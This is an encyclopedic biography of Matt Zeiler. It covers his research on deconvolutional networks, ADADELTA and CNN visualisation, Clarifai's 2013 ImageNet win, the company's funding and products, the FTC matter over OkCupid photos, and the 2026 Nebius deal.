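# Matt Zeiler: From Deep Learning Research to Founding and Running Clarifai

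## Where did Zeiler train, and what did his research contribute?

Matthew Zeiler is a machine learning researcher who founded the image recognition company Clarifai in 2013 and led it as chief executive. The Amsterdam cloud company Nebius (2026) announced in May that he would join as senior vice president of research. Before founding Clarifai, he worked on neural networks as a student in Toronto and New York. Technical surveys still cover two results from those years: a training rule called ADADELTA and a method for looking inside image classifiers.

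### Toronto and New York

Zeiler did a year of pre-medical study at another university before studying Engineering Science at the University of Toronto, where he was in the class of 2009. He told the writer Tyler Irving that he got into AI by pure luck. His residence adviser, Graham Taylor, was a doctoral student of the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2007 Taylor showed him a video of a flickering flame in which a neural network had generated every pixel, and Zeiler realized he could never have written such a program by hand.

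A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes the result through a simple function. A common one, the rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error in the outputs and computing the gradient, which shows how fast the error would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

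Hinton and Taylor supervised Zeiler's undergraduate thesis, which was about pigeons. A group at Queen's University had recorded the birds' movements with markers on the head, torso and feet, but the pigeons' bodies often hid their feet from the cameras. Zeiler, Taylor and colleagues described the work in *Modeling pigeon behavior using a Conditional Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2009). They trained a network on 11,583 frames of motion and used it to generate new movement and fill in the missing markers. The generated pigeons bobbed their heads much as real ones do, but the results for the foot markers were weaker. Predicting one frame ahead, the best network missed by 5.61 mm on average, while a simple linear extrapolation from the previous twelve frames missed by 2.68 mm. Zeiler and colleagues found that a second network layer helped only with predictions further ahead.

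After Toronto, Zeiler did his doctorate at New York University under Rob Fergus, in a machine learning group that also included Yann LeCun, whose 1989 work had introduced convolutional networks. Zeiler says he finished in 2013, but the title page of his dissertation, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Zeiler, 2014), is dated January 2014. He recalls in the acknowledgements that Fergus had a project ready for him the day he arrived.

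### Learning features without labels

That project was about finding repeated patterns in unlabelled images. It drew on the convolutional network, a layered neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image. Each filter is a grid of weights, a few pixels wide, that responds strongly where a patch of the image resembles it. This produces a "feature map" showing where the filter's pattern occurs. A pooling step then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps.

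In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, ran the idea in reverse. Their system starts from feature maps and rebuilds the image, laying down a scaled copy of a filter wherever a map has a non-zero entry and adding up the copies. For an image $x$, filters $f_k$ and maps $z_k$, it looks for the values that make this cost as small as possible (for a single colour channel):

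$$C = \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big\| \sum_k f_k * z_k - x \Big\|^2 + \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in the maps, so most of them end up at zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because only a few entries are non-zero, the filters work best when they match structures common in real images. Training alternates between solving for the maps with the filters fixed and improving the filters with the maps fixed. A second layer takes the first layer's maps as its input.

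When trained on pictures of fruit or city streets, the network learned edges in its first layer, corners and curves in its second, and parallel lines and boxes in its third. Zeiler also tested the features on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories. With 30 training images per category, a classifier using the learned features reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for a standard method with hand-designed features. But the network was slow, taking 55 seconds to solve for the third layer's maps for one small image.

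A year later, *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus, 2011) addressed two weaknesses of the 2010 system. Each higher layer had reconstructed only the output of the layer below it, so the connection to the original image weakened with each layer. The system also handled small changes in shape and position poorly. The new version added pooling and recorded where each maximum had come from in variables called switches. These let a high layer send its values back down to the right places and reconstruct the image itself. The fourth layer now produced nearly whole objects, including faces, without any labels. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose to 71.0%, below the 73.4% a rival group had reached.

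Zeiler then gave up on this approach to recognition, although the switches stayed in use. In the dissertation he explains that accuracy and speed did not scale well, and that the extreme sparsity that produced such tidy features did not help classification. By then, networks trained on labelled images were doing far better.

### Google and ADADELTA

Zeiler spent two summers of his doctorate as an intern at Google, where he worked with Hinton again and had the computer scientist Jeff Dean as a mentor. He told Irving that he left Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, early, once he realised that his NYU models were getting better results than Google's. In his dissertation he gives Google more credit, writing that without what he learned there about training large systems his latest work "would not have been possible". He also says that a study of rectified linear units he worked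 on there became the basis of Google's production speech recognition.

ADADELTA also began at Google, in 2012. It addresses the need to choose a learning rate by hand, the number that is multiplied by a gradient to get a training step. If the rate is too high, the error grows rapidly, and if it is too low, training is very slow. An earlier rule, AdaGrad, gives each weight its own rate by dividing a global rate by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. But the sum only grows, so the steps shrink towards zero, and someone still has to choose the global rate.

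In *ADADELTA*, Zeiler (2012) replaced the ever-growing sum with a running average in which old gradients fade, and used an argument about units to remove the global learning rate. If a weight were measured in metres, a change to it should also be in metres, but a gradient is in error per metre. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the second derivative, gives the right units but requires too much computation for a large network. Rearranging it implies that the missing factor is a ratio of step to gradient, which Zeiler estimated from the sizes of recent steps and gradients.

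Write $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, $G_t$ for the running average of squared gradients and $D_t$ for the running average of squared steps, with both averages starting at zero. The rule for each weight $x$ is then:

$$G_t = \rho\, G_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\, g_t^2$$

$$\Delta x_t = -\frac{\sqrt{D_{t-1}+\epsilon}}{\sqrt{G_t+\epsilon}}\; g_t$$

$$D_t = \rho\, D_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\, \Delta x_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta x_t$$

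Zeiler used a decay $\rho$ of 0.95 and a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.000001. With these values, if the first gradient is 1, $G_1$ is 0.05, and its root is about 0.2236. The numerator is the root of 0.000001, which is 0.001. The weight therefore moves against the gradient by 0.001 / 0.2236 × 1, or about 0.0045. If the first gradient is 100 instead, $G_1$ is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, its root is about 22.36, and the weight moves by 0.001 / 22.36 × 100, again about 0.0045. Ordinary gradient descent would have moved the weight a hundred times as far in the second case as in the first. Keeping the steps equal matters because gradients in different layers of a deep network often differ by several orders of magnitude.

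The same arithmetic shows that $\epsilon$ sets the length of the first step as well as preventing division by zero. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, that step would be ten times as long. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) correctly describes ADADELTA as needing no default learning rate, but the constant $\epsilon$ still partly controls the step size, as a learning rate would.

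Zeiler showed that the choice of constants matters much less with ADADELTA than with plain gradient descent or AdaGrad. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, he varied $\epsilon$ from 0.01 down to 0.00000001 and tried three decay values. After six passes through the data, the test error stayed between 1.83% and 2.59%. Plain gradient descent ranged from 2.26% to 58.10% over five learning rates. AdaGrad ranged from 1.79%, slightly better than ADADELTA's best, to 43.76%. ADADELTA's advantage was therefore that it spared people the search for a good setting. Over fifty passes, the older momentum method, which keeps part of the previous step in each new one, ended with a lower error than ADADELTA. Zeiler suspected that ADADELTA suffered from having no built-in schedule for reducing its step size.

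*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) credits ADADELTA with removing the global learning rate that RMSProp, a method developed in parallel, still needed. It adds that both share pitfalls later found in adaptive methods generally. For the ImageNet network described next, Zeiler and Fergus went back from ADADELTA to momentum, with a starting learning rate of 0.01 that they lowered by hand.

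### Looking inside a convolutional network

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its classification task had 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million labelled training images. Another 50,000 validation images let researchers check a design as they worked, and 100,000 more were used for the final test. Entries were usually scored by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the system's five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network that got 16.4%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

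Few people could say why the network did so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that without such understanding the search for better models comes down to trial and error. The filters of the first layer are easy to inspect, since they act directly on pixels. For the higher layers Zeiler and Fergus took the machinery of the deconvolutional network and attached it to a network that somebody had already trained, as a probe. It works like this:

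1. Run an image through the network and record, at every pooling step, the position of each maximum. These are the switches from 2011.
2. Pick one activation, meaning one number in one feature map, and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded and fill the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
4. Rectify: set any negative values to zero, because the maps on the way up contain none.
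5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the patch it came from.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is an array of pixels.

The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph, with the parts that drove the activation standing out. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations side by side. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects in varied poses. One fifth-layer map responded to photographs with nothing obvious in common, and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

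The method revealed two faults in the 2012 winner. The first-layer filters captured very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that each filter moved 4 pixels at a time. They reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7.

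The new network, which others later named ZFNet after its authors, had a top-5 error of 16.5% on the validation images, against 18.1% for their own copy of the 2012 network and 18.2% for the published original. They describe the 1.7-point gain over the original as a test result, but their table lists it under validation. An average of six networks reached 14.8% on the test images. The visualisations may not account for the whole gain, because the new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, where the 2012 team had split theirs across two processors, and nobody separated the two effects. Widening the middle layers, which involved no visualisation, cut the error by another half a point. Entries in the 2013 contest had already beaten these results by the time the preprint came out, and the version published in 2014 lists Zeiler's own Clarifai entry well ahead of them.

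Zeiler and Fergus also asked which parts of the 2012 network mattered. They removed layers and trained each reduced version from scratch:

| Version of the 2012 network | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| All eight layers | 18.1% |
| Without layer 7 | 18.4% |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

Layers 6 and 7 are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, and they hold most of the network's weights. Removing them raised the error rate by 4.3 points, only slightly more than the 4.0 points from removing two modest-sized convolutional layers. Removing all four layers made performance much worse on both the training images and new ones. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more than any single part. The figures fit that conclusion, although the remaining four-layer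 network also had far fewer weights.

Another experiment tested whether the network recognises an object from the object itself or from its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". They published only two other examples, and both show that the strongest feature, which a researcher would naturally choose to visualise, need not be the one that decides the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture of a hound with people, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog.

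The transfer tests perhaps produced the most lasting results. Zeiler and Fergus froze the first seven layers of their ImageNet network and trained only a new final layer on other collections, after removing the few images that appeared in both. With 30 training images per category, the network reached 86.5% accuracy on Caltech-101, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method and 46.5% for the same network trained from scratch. Zeiler's label-free system of 2011 had reached 71.0% on that benchmark, though it learned from about 3,000 images rather than more than a million. The gap over the best earlier method was wider on the harder Caltech-256, at 74.2% to 55.2% with 60 images per category, and six images per category were enough to beat the earlier record. But on PASCAL, whose photographs often contain several objects, the network scored 3.2 points below the leading contest entry.

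Later researchers have criticized the visualizations more than the numerical results. Within weeks of the preprint, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the projection is almost the same as computing the gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels. The two differ only at the rectified units, where a true gradient passes back through units that were active in the forward pass, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's method keeps whatever is positive in the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus had tried the gradient's version of this step and found the images much less clear.

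Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that the method produces such clear images because it partly recovers the input photograph, a process that has little to do with the network's decision. They concluded the same about guided backpropagation, a refinement that Springenberg and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity* after the original method failed to give sharp images for the higher layers of a network without pooling. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that both methods have fairly high resolution but cannot pick out the target class in an image that contains several classes.

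These objections are serious when someone uses such a picture to explain why a network chose a particular label. They matter less for what Zeiler and Fergus did in 2013, when they used the pictures to find defects in the first two layers and then checked their fix against the error rate. The objections also don't apply to the grey-square test, because it measures the network's output directly.

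## What did Clarifai win at ImageNet in 2013, and how did a company come of it?

Clarifai won the classification task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge when the company was a few weeks old. Zeiler was the only team member it listed. By his own account, he had already turned down Google and Microsoft to start the company, so it did not grow out of the prize. But in an interview with Kaustubh Katdare, *How Matthew Zeiler Created 'Clarifai'*, he said the win brought in press, investors and customers.

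### The five winning entries

Twenty-four teams took part that year across the contest's three tasks. A team could enter several versions of its system. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, the organisers' own table, ranks every version by top-5 error. These are Clarifai's five, followed by the best entry from each of the next four teams:

| Team | What the entry combined | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
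| Clarifai | Several networks, plus one trained on 5,000 categories | 11.197% |
| Clarifai | Several networks, plus one trained on other data with 1,000 categories | 11.537% |
| Clarifai | Several networks | 11.743% |
| Clarifai | Several networks, another attempt | 12.150% |
| Clarifai | One network | 12.535% |
| National University of Singapore | Convolutional networks and older classifiers | 12.953% |
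| ZF (Zeiler and Fergus, New York University) | Five networks of four designs | 13.511% |
| Andrew Howard | Several networks working at different resolutions | 13.555% |
| OverFeat (New York University) | Seven networks | 14.182% |

Zeiler said in Kaptur's *10 questions for a founder*, an early interview, that his work had won "the top 5 positions", and his author page on Clarifai's blog, *Matthew Zeiler*, has a similar line. The claim is accurate but easy to misread, because all five positions went to versions of one system, submitted by one entrant. Ranked by team, Clarifai came first and Singapore second. The fifth entry is perhaps the most impressive, since it was a single network and still made 418 fewer errors than Singapore's best combination of many networks.

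Clarifai's best entry made 1,756 fewer errors than Singapore's on the 100,000 test images. This slightly overstates Clarifai's lead, because its top two entries used extra training data and Singapore's did not. Without extra data, Clarifai's best error rate was 11.743%, or 1,210 fewer errors than Singapore. The organisers' later paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), uses this error rate as the company's main result.

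Russakovsky and colleagues also checked whether Clarifai's lead could be due to the choice of test images. They drew new test sets at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and recalculated each team's error rate at least 20,000 times. The middle 99.9% of the results ran from 11.41% to 12.08% for Clarifai without extra data, and from 12.60% to 13.30% for Singapore. The ranges do not overlap, so chance in the choice of images is very unlikely to explain the lead.

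### Why ZFNet was not the winner

ZFNet, the network in Zeiler and Fergus's paper on visualisation, did not win in 2013, though people often credit it with the win. The two men entered separately from Clarifai, as "ZF" for New York University, and came third among the teams. Their entry averaged networks of several designs, so it was not just the published ZFNet. Abai's *A Decade of Deep CNN Archs* correctly says that ZFNet did not win but wrongly calls it the runner-up; Singapore came second. ZF finished only 44 errors ahead of Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, and the 99.9% ranges for the two overlap almost completely.

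The two teams are easy to confuse because Zeiler was on both, and the descriptions they gave the organisers are nearly the same. Both describe large convolutional networks, each trained on a single Nvidia graphics processor, with designs chosen by looking at the learned features.

Yet Clarifai's network had a considerably lower error rate than the published one. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) lists a test error of 16.1% for a single network from the Zeiler and Fergus paper and 12.5% for a single Clarifai network. Zeiler's contest description does not explain the 3.6-point difference. It gives the number of weights but not the layers or filter sizes.

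Two entries in ImageNet's 2014 results suggest that the design may not have been the main difference. A team called XYZ scored 12.375% with what it called a "single ZF net", and Liu Liu scored 16.032% with MattNet, which was also based on the Zeiler and Fergus paper. If both kept close to the published design, choices about training and testing could have changed the score by as much as the gap between ZFNet and Clarifai's network.

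### How the system worked

Zeiler shrank each training photograph to 256 pixels and subtracted the average value at each pixel position. He trained the network on random 224-pixel crops, sometimes flipped left to right, so one photograph supplied many slightly different examples. He also used dropout, a technique from Hinton's group that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that no unit depends too heavily on particular others. The network had 65 million weights and trained for ten days on one graphics processor.

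The network that won in 2012 had 60 million weights and trained for about a week on two processors, according to ImageNet's results page, and it also used dropout. Size therefore does not explain Clarifai's improvement over it. Zeiler credited the visualisations, which he said had made it clearer why a network performed well and had led him to a powerful design. The visualisations may help explain why Clarifai beat the 2012 network, but they can't explain why it beat ZF, which used the same technique.

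The last step was to average the predictions of several networks, which cancels some of their individual mistakes. Each network gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and the five categories with the highest averages become the system's guesses. Clarifai's best combination without extra data made 792 fewer errors on the test than its single network. Adding the network trained on 5,000 categories reduced the errors by another 546.

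### The other winners, and the years on either side

Clarifai entered only the classification task, not localisation, in which a system also had to draw a box around the object it named. The OverFeat team won localisation with an error of 29.9%, against 46.4% for the only other team. Its members included Fergus and LeCun, so Fergus was on two university teams that competed in classification against his student's company. *A Taxonomy of Deep Convolutional Neural Nets for Computer Vision* (2016) calls OverFeat the top performer of 2013, which is true of localisation but not of classification, where it came fifth.

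The remaining task, detection, required systems to find every object from 200 categories in a picture. A team from the University of Amsterdam and the company Euvision Technologies won it, with the best score in 130 of the categories. Its system relied mainly on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. Learned features were dominant in classification by 2013 but not yet in detection.

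The organisers kept the same classification images from 2012 to 2014, so the winning results are comparable. Without extra data, the winning error rate was 16.422% in 2012, 11.743% for Clarifai in 2013 and 6.656% for Google's GoogLeNet in 2014. Clarifai's error rate was 28% lower than the 2012 winner's, and GoogLeNet's was 43% lower than Clarifai's. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet as a network with 22 layers of weights. The team averaged seven versions of it.

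In 2014, nine teams using only the supplied data beat Clarifai's 11.743% error, and Clarifai was not among that year's listed entrants. By 2017, the contest's last year, the winning error was 2.25%. Some later accounts omit Clarifai's result. The table of winners in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) skips 2013, so the error appears to fall from 16.4% to 6.7% in one step, though Clarifai's entry had achieved nearly half of that reduction.

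### Starting the company

Before Clarifai, Zeiler started Review-Mate, which sold review booklets he wrote from his own course notes. He told Irving that Clarifai began with new models he built alone in his apartment, separately from his university work.

The exact founding date is not entirely clear. Zeiler told Kaptur that he started the company just as he graduated in the autumn of 2013, and he told Katdare that he incorporated it weeks before the ImageNet win. The contest timetable (ImageNet 2013) set a deadline of 15 November and allowed updates until 22 November. The results workshop was on 7 December, where Zeiler spoke first among the classification entrants. Incorporation in October or November fits these accounts and dates, and Katdare gives November. Zeiler's dissertation is dated January 2014, so he was probably running the company before he had finished the university's paperwork.

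The job offers came earlier, in the summer of 2013. According to Forbes India's *Clarifais AI Can Go Toe to Toe With Those of Google* (2017), Alan Eustace, then a senior vice president at Google, called Zeiler to recruit him. Zeiler recalled that Google's offer was among the highest it had ever made to a new graduate. Microsoft offered more within days, and Google matched it. Apple also wanted to talk, and Mark Zuckerberg tried in person to persuade him to join Facebook's new AI research group.

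Most of this rests on Zeiler's word. He would not tell Forbes India how much Google had offered, and Google declined to comment. In Built In's *Meet the man who taught computers to see* (2016), Google's offer is the largest it had ever made to a new graduate, Microsoft doubles it, and everything happens before Zeiler leaves his Google internship. But Forbes India puts Eustace's call a few weeks after Zeiler left. The companies involved and Zeiler's decision to turn them down are the same in both accounts.

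Zeiler told Built In that he started the company because it was a childhood dream and, repeating an earlier claim, because he thought his New York models were ahead of Google's. The 2013 contest could not settle that claim, because Google did not enter. Clarifai beat teams that included researchers from Microsoft, IBM and Adobe, and the best of those teams had an error of 15.193%. Google entered and won in 2014, beating Clarifai's 2013 result by a wide margin for the time, though it had had another year to work.

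### First products and customers

Clarifai turned the winning networks into a product, an API through which a customer's software could send a picture and get back a list of tags. Zeiler told Katdare that the first version came out a little less than a year after he founded the company, which would be the second half of 2014. With it, a business could add image recognition to a website without training a network or hiring someone who knew how.

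Zeiler told Kaptur that the early technology had two parts. One was a classifier that produced the tags, and the other measured how alike two images looked so that a user could search with a picture instead of words. He expected customers in stock photography, online shopping, advertising, social networks and medical imaging.

He also told Kaptur that outside researchers had found that a network from the end of his doctorate performed as well as people. But the people in that study saw each image for only a tenth of a second. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a trained person with time to look has an error rate of about 5% on the ImageNet task, less than half of Clarifai's winning rate.

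Clarifai's investors helped it find its first customers. Zeiler told Katdare that a new company has to earn trust, and that introductions from early backers gave him a start. In January 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that Clarifai's software could analyse several hundred images per second for its clients. In October 2016, Built In listed Touchnote, the photography site 500px, the media company BuzzFeed and the consumer goods company Unilever as customers. Clarifai also put a free demonstration on its website and released an iPhone app. According to Vice's *How one visual search startup plans to one up TinEye*, the app was mainly for publicity, since the company's real business was selling services to other companies.

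The product soon went beyond the contest's 1,000 categories. By the time of the interview with Katdare, the general model covered more than 11,000 concepts, including ideas and emotions as well as objects. Separate models handled narrower subjects. For example, the general model might tag a picture as food, while the food model could identify it as pizza.

Customers could teach the system more specific concepts of their own, which Zeiler said took seconds. His transfer tests with Fergus make that plausible. By reusing a trained network, a customer could get a working classifier from a handful of pictures, whereas training one from scratch would have taken thousands.

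## How did Zeiler finance and run Clarifai before moving to Nebius?

Zeiler ran Clarifai for about twelve and a half years with the help of venture capital. During that time, the business moved from labelling pictures to running AI models for other developers. Clarifai also trained facial recognition models on photographs from the dating site OkCupid without the users' knowledge, which led to a federal case against OkCupid in 2026.

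### Three rounds of funding

Clarifai announced three large rounds:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $10 million | Union Square Ventures | Hiring business staff and adding features |
| October 2016 | $30 million | Menlo Ventures | Giving developers visual search |
| October 2021 | $60 million | New Enterprise Associates | Moving beyond images to other unstructured data, such as text and audio |

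These add up to exactly $100 million, and press coverage of the 2021 round gave the same total. But Clarifai had taken money before April 2015. OkCupid's founders had invested by September 2014, according to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed in March 2026. The total may leave out this early money, or the 2015 figure may include some of it, since early backers often lend a start-up money that turns into shares at the next round.

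Clarifai raised its third round five years after its second. By then it was competing with the large cloud companies. Google had introduced an image tagging service, Cloud Vision, at the end of 2015, and Amazon launched Rekognition in November 2016, a month after Clarifai's second round. Both could sell image recognition to businesses that already rented their servers, while Clarifai had about 100 customers in 2017.

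In May 2019 Clarifai laid off about 20% of its staff. Its last large investment had come two and a half years earlier, and the next was more than two years away. The timing fits a shortage of money, though Clarifai may have had other reasons for the layoffs.

### From tagging pictures to running models

Clarifai added custom training and search by picture to its API with the second version, in 2016. In 2017 it released a kit for running its models on a phone with no internet connection, and in 2018 it released a version that customers could install on their own servers. The server version suited organisations that could not send their pictures to an outside company. Building it also gave Clarifai's engineers practice in making models run on many kinds of machine, which is close to what Nebius later wanted from them.

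Clarifai later added leading language models, both open-source and from other companies, in version 9.5 of its platform, according to the release list on its blog. It had built its business on its own models, and customers could now also pay it to run models developed elsewhere.

By July 2025 Clarifai was advertising itself mainly as a place to run AI. That month it announced hosting for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to reach outside tools and data, according to TechIntelPro's *Clarifai Enhances Agentic AI with MCP Server Hosting and OpenAI-Compatible APIs* (2025). It also offered an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so developers could switch software written for OpenAI's models to models on Clarifai with few changes. Clarifai claimed that these updates and related tools cut operating costs by "up to 10x", which is a maximum rather than a typical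 saving.

Later that month, a press release carried in TechIntelPro's *Clarifai Named Challenger in GigaOm AI Infrastructure Report* (2025) promoted the analyst firm GigaOm's rating of Clarifai for AI infrastructure, not image recognition. In its Amazon cloud marketplace listing, AWS's *Clarifai API*, Clarifai called itself "the leading hybrid cloud AI orchestration platform".

Compute orchestration is software that assigns AI workloads to processors across different clouds and private machines. A company might own a few servers and rent more from two cloud providers. Orchestration lets its engineers manage everything from one portal instead of deciding where each model runs and setting it up separately in each place. The software can fill the company's own machines first, rent others when demand rises and release them when it falls. This saves money because fewer expensive processors sit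 idle.

Clarifai also began to retire its older products. In an undated notice, it told users that a long list of models, including ones for recognising clothing, travel scenes and celebrities' faces, would stop accepting public requests after 31 December. Clarifai suggested replacing them with language models and vision-language models, which take pictures and text. These can sort pictures into categories that the user describes in words, without any example pictures. Ten years earlier, one of Clarifai's attractions had been that customers needed only a handful of examples.

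This change in the technology probably weakened the original business at least as much as competition from Google and Amazon did. Zuzana Raidová (2026) still defends specialised models in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026*, arguing that they are faster and cost less per request, which matters to a shop tagging huge numbers of product photographs. She heads marketing at Ximilar, which sells such models, so she has an interest in saying this, but the point about cost is reasonable for a narrow task repeated many times.

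Clarifai ended its free plan, which had allowed a limited number of operations each month, with *Release 12.1* (2026) in February, three months before the Nebius deal.

### The OkCupid photographs

In September 2014, when Clarifai was less than a year old and collecting training data, Zeiler emailed Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders. He wrote that he had "just realized that OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to court documents quoted in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

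OkCupid agreed to help. The FTC alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved in the transfer. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no service in return. The companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the data.

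The FTC's explanation is that all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. One was still OkCupid's president, and another was chief executive of Match Group, LLC, part of the dating business that had bought OkCupid in 2011.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or when the law required it. OkCupid promised to tell users before sharing their information with anyone else and to let them opt out. The FTC alleges that Clarifai was in none of the permitted categories and that OkCupid never told its users or let them opt out.

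The transfer became public in July 2019, when Zeiler told the New York Times that Clarifai had built a database of faces from OkCupid images. He said Clarifai had access because some of OkCupid's founders had invested in it, and that it had used the images to build a service that estimated the age, sex and race of people in pictures.

OkCupid gave a very different account. According to the FTC, OkCupid and Match executives prepared a statement to the newspaper that obscured what had happened, and OkCupid told users that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. Zeiler's account matches the FTC's later allegations about the source of the photographs and the reason for the access.

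A private plaintiff in Illinois sued Clarifai, accusing it of breaking the state's biometric privacy law by taking facial data from OkCupid without users' consent. A federal court dismissed the case in 2021 because Clarifai had too little connection with Illinois. The company had sold to two customers there, for a total of seven cents, according to the National Law Review. The court therefore did not decide whether Clarifai had broken the law.

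The FTC's investigation, which began after the newspaper article, took much longer. In 2020 the agency formally demanded information from Match, and two years later it was still asking a federal court to make Match hand over documents (Bloomberg Law, *Match Faces Probe Over Dating Photos' Alleged Use in Database*, 2022). The court enforced the demand. The FTC has since accused Match and OkCupid of trying to obstruct the investigation.

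On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed its complaint with a proposed settlement. The defendants were Match Group Americas and Humor Rainbow, the company that operates OkCupid. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), they neither admit nor deny the allegations and pay no money. The order forbids them to misrepresent how OkCupid collects, uses, shares or deletes personal information. It also requires them to keep records and submit compliance reports, and it expires after 20 years. A judge must sign the order before it takes effect, and the FTC's case page lists the case as pending.

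Some Democrats in Congress thought the settlement too weak. Reuters reported that the FTC has no authority to fine companies for the kind of violation it alleged, which explains the lack of a penalty but not why the other terms are so light. *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, says the order lacks duties that many earlier FTC privacy settlements imposed, such as running a privacy programme.

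The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the order places no duties on it. The case concerned promises OkCupid made to its users, and the FTC did not allege that Zeiler knew the transfer broke them. Still, he asked for the photographs, and his company accepted personal data about millions of people without written terms.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, which it had held for up to eleven and a half years. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties. Deleting the models matters because they can still use what they learned from the photographs after the photographs are deleted. The evidence for the deletion is Clarifai's own statements, and the company did not answer Reuters' questions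 about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

### The agreement with Nebius

Less than a month later, on 12 May 2026, Nebius announced that Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineering and research team would join it. Some outlets and competitors called this an acquisition, but Nebius did not buy the company. Its lawyers, in Paul, Weiss' *Nebius to License AI Technology, Welcome Core Team From Clarifai* (2026), describe an agreement to license technology and hire people. The parts of Clarifai were divided as follows:

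| Part of Clarifai | What the agreement did with it |
|---|---|
| Zeiler and a select group of engineers and researchers | Moved to Nebius |
| Patents on inference, compute orchestration and related technology | Sold to Nebius |
| Current inference and reasoning software | Licensed to Nebius permanently, but not exclusively |
| Older computer vision models | Left out |
| US government and defence products, contracts and intellectual property | Left out |
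| Clarifai name and trademark | Left out |

The licence is not exclusive, so Clarifai could in principle license the same software to others. The two companies did not publish the full terms, so it is unclear whether Clarifai kept the right to use the patents it sold. Zeiler confirmed in Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), posted on 19 May, that some staff would not be moving. The agreement left Clarifai with its name, original product line and defence business, but without its founder or core engineers.

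Nebius did not disclose the price either, so it is unclear whether investors recovered their $100 million. Reuters lists the chip maker Nvidia among them. Nebius had recently agreed to pay $643 million for Eigen AI, another company that makes models run more efficiently, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai’s compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026). That price was for a whole company, so it is a poor guide to what Nebius paid for part of Clarifai.

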